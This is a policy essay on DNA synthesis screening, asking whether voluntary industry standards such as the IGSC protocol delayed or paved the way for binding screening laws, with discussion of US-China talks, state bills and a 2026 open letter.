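China and Russia both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Each member state must prevent anyone on its territory, including private individuals, from making such weapons. A government could do this by requiring DNA companies to screen orders, but the treaty doesn't mention screening, and general prohibitions are an easier way to comply. India's law implementing the treaty, for example, bans work on biological weapons but has no specific biosecurity rules under it, according to Namdeo and Ameneiros.

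The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001, and members have never agreed on another. In December 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Two years later it ended a session without agreeing even to create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to support cooperation. Relations between Russia and the United States were already poor. In 2022 Russia had used the treaty's formal procedures to accuse the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States denied.

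In RSIS's *Voluntary Weapons Control* (2026), Dirk van der Kley of the Australian National University argues that governments have limited interest in regulating the technologies behind biological weapons because the weapons have worked badly on the battlefield. The Biological Weapons Convention was built around state-run facilities, but most of the relevant skill is now in companies and universities. Private firms have ended up governing the risk by default. He considers this unsustainable, partly because firms lack the information about customers that governments have.

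His explanation seems incomplete. A terrorist could still kill a great many people with a weapon that is useless to an army, and a government with no military use for such weapons gives up nothing by keeping them from others. ChinaTalk makes roughly this case for China. Each may be right about a different negotiation, since states have little interest in inspecting each other's laboratories but could still want to police their own DNA companies.

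That distinction makes talks between Washington and Beijing more promising than a new treaty. After a summit between Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that the two countries would start talking about AI safety, including how to keep terrorists from misusing AI. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, wants biosecurity high on the agenda. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a regular exchange, with the next meeting due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

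ChinaTalk had proposed earlier that month that the talks take up DNA screening. It argued that screening differs from arms control, in which each side gives something up on condition that the other does too, and a side that keeps the bargain while the other cheats ends up weaker. Each country can adopt screening alone, for its own protection, and then show the other what it has done. If China requires screening and the United States is slow to follow, China is still safer than before. A series of such steps can build trust.

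Screening DNA orders would not require either country to slow its AI development, and the cost falls mainly on DNA companies. ChinaTalk plays down the fear of falling behind in biotechnology, because ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years. That argument is more reassuring for drug developers than for a DNA company whose foreign competitor does not screen orders and delivers sooner.

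Showing the other country what one has done is harder. A published regulation is little evidence of how companies handle suspicious orders. Tests with fake orders would be convincing, but a foreign team would presumably need Beijing's permission to send them to Chinese companies. The United States could not offer China much better evidence about American companies, because NIST has not yet implemented its own testing program.

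## Do private norms delay binding law or prepare it?

Neither China nor the United States has a law that requires every DNA company to screen its orders, although leading companies in both countries have screened voluntarily for years. The voluntary screening may be part of the reason, because people have less cause to demand a law when companies seem to have the problem under control. But voluntary screening can also bring a law closer, because it shows legislators that the practice is workable and gives the companies that pay for it a grievance against those that don't. Berman regards private standards as filling a gap until governments act, which is fine as long as the standards don't also delay government action.

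### How a voluntary standard can keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by acting first. In the model, people who want a law have to organize, raise money and persuade legislators, and they do so only if the law would bring enough improvement to justify the money and effort. An industry can therefore avoid the law by fixing just enough of the problem that a campaign about the rest is no longer worth running.

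Suppose, with invented numbers, that unscreened DNA orders cause $100 million of expected harm. A law would remove all of it, but a successful campaign for the law would cost $30 million, and compliance would cost companies $40 million. The companies could instead spend $20 million on a voluntary standard that removes $75 million of the harm.

| | Without the standard | With the standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
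| Harm left for a law to remove | $100 million | $25 million |
| Cost of a campaign | $30 million | $30 million |
| Public's net result from campaigning | Gain of $70 million | Loss of $5 million |
| Outcome | Law | No law |

The companies save $20 million. The public also does slightly better, because it avoids $75 million of harm at no cost, while the law would have given it a net gain of only $70 million. Preventing a law is therefore not always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later study, accepts that voluntary rules can leave society better off, but only if the companies make a genuine effort.

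The example turns out differently if people misjudge the standard. If the standard appears to remove $75 million of harm but really removes $40 million, the public still won't campaign, and it ends up $30 million worse off than it would be with the law. This mistake is easy to make about DNA screening. Anyone with the right equipment can measure what a factory puts into a river, but there has been no known attack with synthetic DNA, so nobody can judge screening by the attacks it fails to stop. Until recently, outsiders could hardly test the screening either.

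Maxwell and colleagues also examined data on toxic chemical releases. They treated growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that companies reduced their releases after membership grew. Companies may also cut pollution to save money, as Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, but that wouldn't explain why the reductions followed the growth of conservation groups. The data are decent evidence that companies respond to a threat of regulation, but they don't show that the response prevented any particular law.

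DNA screening has never had a large membership movement behind it, and fewer than 50 people in the world work on it full-time. Campaigning for a law would have been expensive for so few people, so even a weak standard might have been enough to dissuade them. Or perhaps nobody would have campaigned anyway, in which case the companies' standard made no difference to the law.

A later model also accounts for timing. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, show that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

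### What people want once companies have acted

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law. They ran experiments on six environmental issues to see how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary programs by companies. The conservation group Audubon helped recruit the activists. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

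One of the three explains the strategy in a 2019 article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Companies try to convince citizens, activists and politicians that they are already solving the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

The result for officials matters most for DNA screening, since few voters have heard of it. The IGSC never included every company, but officials often heard that its members had about 80% of the market, which may have sounded close enough to all of it. Still, this kind of experiment measures what people say they want, and a legislature may do something else.

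Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which companies' announcements of new practices could increase public support for a law requiring those practices. People may take these announcements as a sign that the issue needs regulation. The effect varied with people's political orientation.

The two results may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary program, while the other experiments were about laws that would require what companies had already begun to do. A voluntary standard could make a matching law more popular and a tougher one less so. If that holds for DNA screening, the IGSC protocol should have helped proposals to make screening compulsory and hurt proposals that went further, such as George Church's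 2004 idea of licensing synthesis machines.

This fits the record fairly well. Governments have adopted most of the companies' practices in some form, while the licenses and the clearinghouse for suspicious orders that Church proposed still don't exist. But licenses and a clearinghouse are harder to set up than a screening rule, and they might have failed even if there had been no private standard.

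### The chemical industry's program

The best-known study of a voluntary standard concerns Responsible Care, a program that the main American chemical trade association started in 1989 because the industry had a poor public image. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared participating companies with other chemical companies, using the toxic release figures that factories report to the federal government. The participants improved more slowly than the others.

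King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, even when an industry puts strong social pressure on its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the difficulty in terms of three problems:

- **Adverse selection.** The companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from joining a program with a good name.
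- **Moral hazard.** A member may relax once it can use that name.
- **Free riding.** A company that does nothing still benefits when the industry's reputation improves.

Adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding could all affect the IGSC. Its entry test limits adverse selection. It has less protection against moral hazard, because it doesn't retest members, and none against free riding by companies that never join.

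By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its program, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes later research finding that participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste. The 2000 findings therefore shouldn't count against voluntary programs in general, and the improvement suggests that outside checks may help.

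King also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' stock prices by making the public less worried about chemical production. This indirectly supports the argument that private norms delay binding law, because the program reassured people even though its members were improving more slowly than outsiders. Investors may have valued that reassurance partly because it lowered the risk of new laws, though companies also benefit from a calmer public in other ways, such as having fewer disputes with their neighbors.

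Companies may have good reasons to regulate themselves even if no law is likely. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after companies formed their self-regulatory body. DNA companies have a similar shared interest. Epstein and colleagues write that everyone in the industry knows how badly a disaster involving synthetic DNA would hurt future sales. A company worried about this would want its competitors to screen orders regardless of what Congress was planning.

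### The years when nobody revised the guidance

Several events in the history of DNA screening fit the argument that private norms delay binding law. The first consortium wanted to avoid ill-conceived laws, and the federal group that met in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance partly because it would need no new regulatory machinery. The government then left its 2010 guidance largely alone until 2018. Carter and Friedman found wide compliance in 2015, and an official with more urgent work could easily have taken that as a reason not to revisit the guidance.

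But the IGSC cannot have caused the original choice of guidance over law, because officials made it more than two years before the IGSC existed. Individual companies were already screening by then, which may have made a law look less necessary. Epstein and colleagues emphasize other reasons, mainly that guidelines would be easier to update. They also write that the founders of the 2006 consortium wanted well-defined regulation in place before anything bad happened. Those companies opposed bad laws rather than all laws, although a company could use that position to oppose any law it disliked.

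The years from 2010 to 2018, when officials did little, are better evidence that private norms delay binding law, but Epstein and colleagues don't explain the inaction. Carter and Friedman argued for a funding condition in the same report that described high compliance, so they didn't treat compliance as a reason to stop.

Many specialists also thought there was little need for a law. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcomed the 2010 guidance as cheap, adaptable and easy for other countries to adopt, and argued against calls for stricter oversight. Some experts still consider the risk low and screening requirements largely symbolic, because they think existing oversight already keeps the laboratories that use synthetic DNA safe and secure. Anyone who believed this would have opposed a law whether or not the IGSC existed.

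### Maryland's bill

Gronvall did support a mandatory rule in 2021, when she testified for Maryland's House Bill 1256, introduced on 8 February. The bill would have given the state's health department until 2023 to write guidelines for screening DNA sequences and customers, and to set up a system for certifying providers and reviewing their compliance. Anyone receiving state resources would have had to buy only from certified providers, and uncertified providers would have risked daily fines. No American government has ever imposed rules as strict on the industry.

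Pam Kasemeyer argued on behalf of the Maryland Tech Council for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. The bill was withdrawn on 5 April, before any floor vote.

Her argument was reasonable, because a provider in another state would not want to follow 50 different lists of dangerous sequences. But in April 2021 no federal rule was on the way, only a revision of HHS's voluntary guidance. Calling for a federal law meant, in practice, having no law for the time being, and more than five years later Congress still hasn't passed one. An industry that wanted to avoid regulation could have made the same argument.

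It is hard to blame the IGSC for this. The council spoke for Maryland's technology companies in general, and its patchwork argument did not depend on the claim that companies were already handling the problem. State bills fail for many reasons, and the council's testimony may not have decided this one.

California's weaker law of the following year refers to the IGSC's criteria and neither requires providers to get a license nor subjects them to fines. The contrast fits the idea that private standards help laws that match them and do little for stricter ones, though two bills are too few to establish a pattern.

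### Why companies that screen may come to want a law

A voluntary standard divides an industry into companies that pay for screening and companies that don't, though people who argue that private norms delay law usually treat the industry as a single actor that wants to be left alone. The companies that pay may start to see a law as protection. In her article for AEI, Anemone Franz argues that a general requirement would turn the cost of careful screening into a competitive advantage. Companies also have reason to fear that a case of misuse would lead to much harsher rules.

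A law could also protect companies in court. Epstein and colleagues describe a moderate view of the risk, in which standard checks for everyone would reduce companies' liability and so encourage investment in the industry.

The companies' behavior partly supports this. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the American biotechnology companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills in line with the 2024 framework. Companies using a voluntary standard to prevent a law would not normally endorse such bills.

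Private practice also made screening easier to legislate. In 2006, the government's advisory board had no agreed screening method to make compulsory. A few years later, officials could have required a method that companies had already shown they could use.

Mehta and Hopkins explain the recent increase in screening proposals using political scientist John Kingdon's theory that governments act when public attention to a problem, a workable solution and favorable politics coincide. A private standard can supply the solution while reducing attention to the problem. Between 2010 and 2018, officials had a solution but little reason to use it. The synthesis of horsepox, the coronavirus pandemic and the progress of AI later drew attention to the problem.

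The economists' model can also explain this change. If AI doubled the harm in the invented example to $200 million and the voluntary standard still removed $75 million, a law could remove the other $125 million. A campaign costing $30 million would then be well worth it. The same standard could therefore delay a law for years but no longer delay it once the danger grew.

### The open letter of June 2026

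The clearest sign of support for a law is the open letter that FAI and the Institute for Progress organized and published on 3 June 2026. The signers included life scientists, national security experts, former White House officials, leaders of DNA companies and the heads of four major AI developers. They asked American legislators to require screening for both DNA orders and the machines that make DNA.

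The signers also wanted providers to record every order and its sequence, partly because people who know their orders are traceable are less likely to misuse what they buy.

Their claims about AI were more cautious than one might expect from AI executives. They noted that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. But they called the evidence on current threats "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

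The letter's signers used voluntary screening as an argument for a law, pointing out that many of the largest and most responsible providers already screen and keep records. They also warned against a patchwork of state laws, as the Maryland Tech Council had in 2021, but did not ask states to wait. They suggested that states base their requirements on existing federal and industry guidelines. If states followed this advice, private rules would become the starting point for state laws.

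They urged Congress to act during its current session, but the bills that would cover the whole market are still pending. Mehta and Hopkins note that Congress has been passing fewer bills than ever. Company support evidently isn't enough to produce a law quickly, so it is hard to blame the latest part of the delay on the companies that now want one.

### Who would gain from a mandate

A less flattering explanation of why companies ask for regulation is regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest members, bends regulation to its own advantage. Mehta and Hopkins see this risk in a screening law.

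The effect depends on which costs a law imposes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that running an approved screening system and passing an annual audit costs any company $100,000 a year. A provider with 100,000 orders a year would pay $1 per order, and one with 1,000 orders would pay $100. Typical gene-length orders are priced at $70 to $210, so the small provider might have to close. Paying someone to review suspicious orders is less of a problem, because a small company has fewer of them. Free software would help a small provider check sequences, but the provider would still have to pay for the audit.

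Copying a private standard into law can make this problem worse. If Congress adopted the IGSC's rules because they were ready and tested, small companies would have to follow rules they had no vote on. A finished text is useful to legislators, but it also benefits the companies that wrote it.

This suspicion doesn't show that a mandate is a bad idea, since a large company can want to burden its competitors and still be right that they should screen. But it means that companies' support for "a law" reveals less than their support for particular clauses. Mehta and Hopkins write that industry has broadly supported putting screening requirements into law but that the details matter, citing confidential conversations with leaders of the IGSC and the SBRC. Because those conversations are confidential, outsiders can't tell which details the companies would resist.

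The AI companies may have signed for different reasons. Screening would cost them almost nothing, since they don't sell DNA, and it would make their own products safer to release. A rule on DNA companies might also reduce the demand for stricter rules on AI models, much as the voluntary environmental programs did for environmental rules. There is no direct evidence that the executives had this in mind, and the larger AI developers must already follow California's law on frontier models. The executives may simply believe, like many biosecurity specialists, that screening is one of the best available protections.

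Whatever their motives, the AI executives' support is poor evidence that private norms help bring about binding law. Their companies had never borne the cost of screening DNA orders, so their support doesn't show how following a voluntary standard affects a company's attitude toward binding rules. The DNA companies' endorsements are better evidence because those companies were asking to be regulated themselves.

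### How to tell delay from preparation

No one can observe what would have happened after 2009 without the IGSC. Congress might have passed a law by 2015, or DNA companies might have kept screening in their own ways with no law. Comparisons with other places and technologies can still suggest which outcome was more likely.

If private standards were the main obstacle to binding law, laws should have come sooner where the standards were weak. India appears to have no IGSC members, yet it has no general screening requirement either. This is weak evidence against the idea that the IGSC held back a law that would otherwise have passed, though India's weaker diplomatic ties with the United States may also explain why it has no requirement.

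AI offers a similar comparison. Binding laws covered general-purpose models, whose developers had already written safety frameworks, but largely missed specialized biological models, few of which had any safeguards. The most likely reason is that legislators were worried about the most powerful models, so the private rules may have had little influence on which models the laws covered.

Government records from 2010 to 2018 would be more direct evidence. The case that private norms delayed binding law would be much stronger if officials wrote that they could leave the guidance alone because companies were already complying. If they wrote instead about staff shortages or doubts about the threat, the IGSC would look largely irrelevant in those years. None of the published histories quotes either kind of document.

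The next test will be what DNA companies say about the parts of the pending bills that go beyond their own protocol, especially regular audits and penalties. A company that supports compulsory screening but opposes audits would be trying to turn its existing practice into law without the checks that practice lacks. If companies also supported audits, that would be strong evidence that they now want an enforceable law, but it wouldn't show whether their voluntary standard delayed one before 2018.
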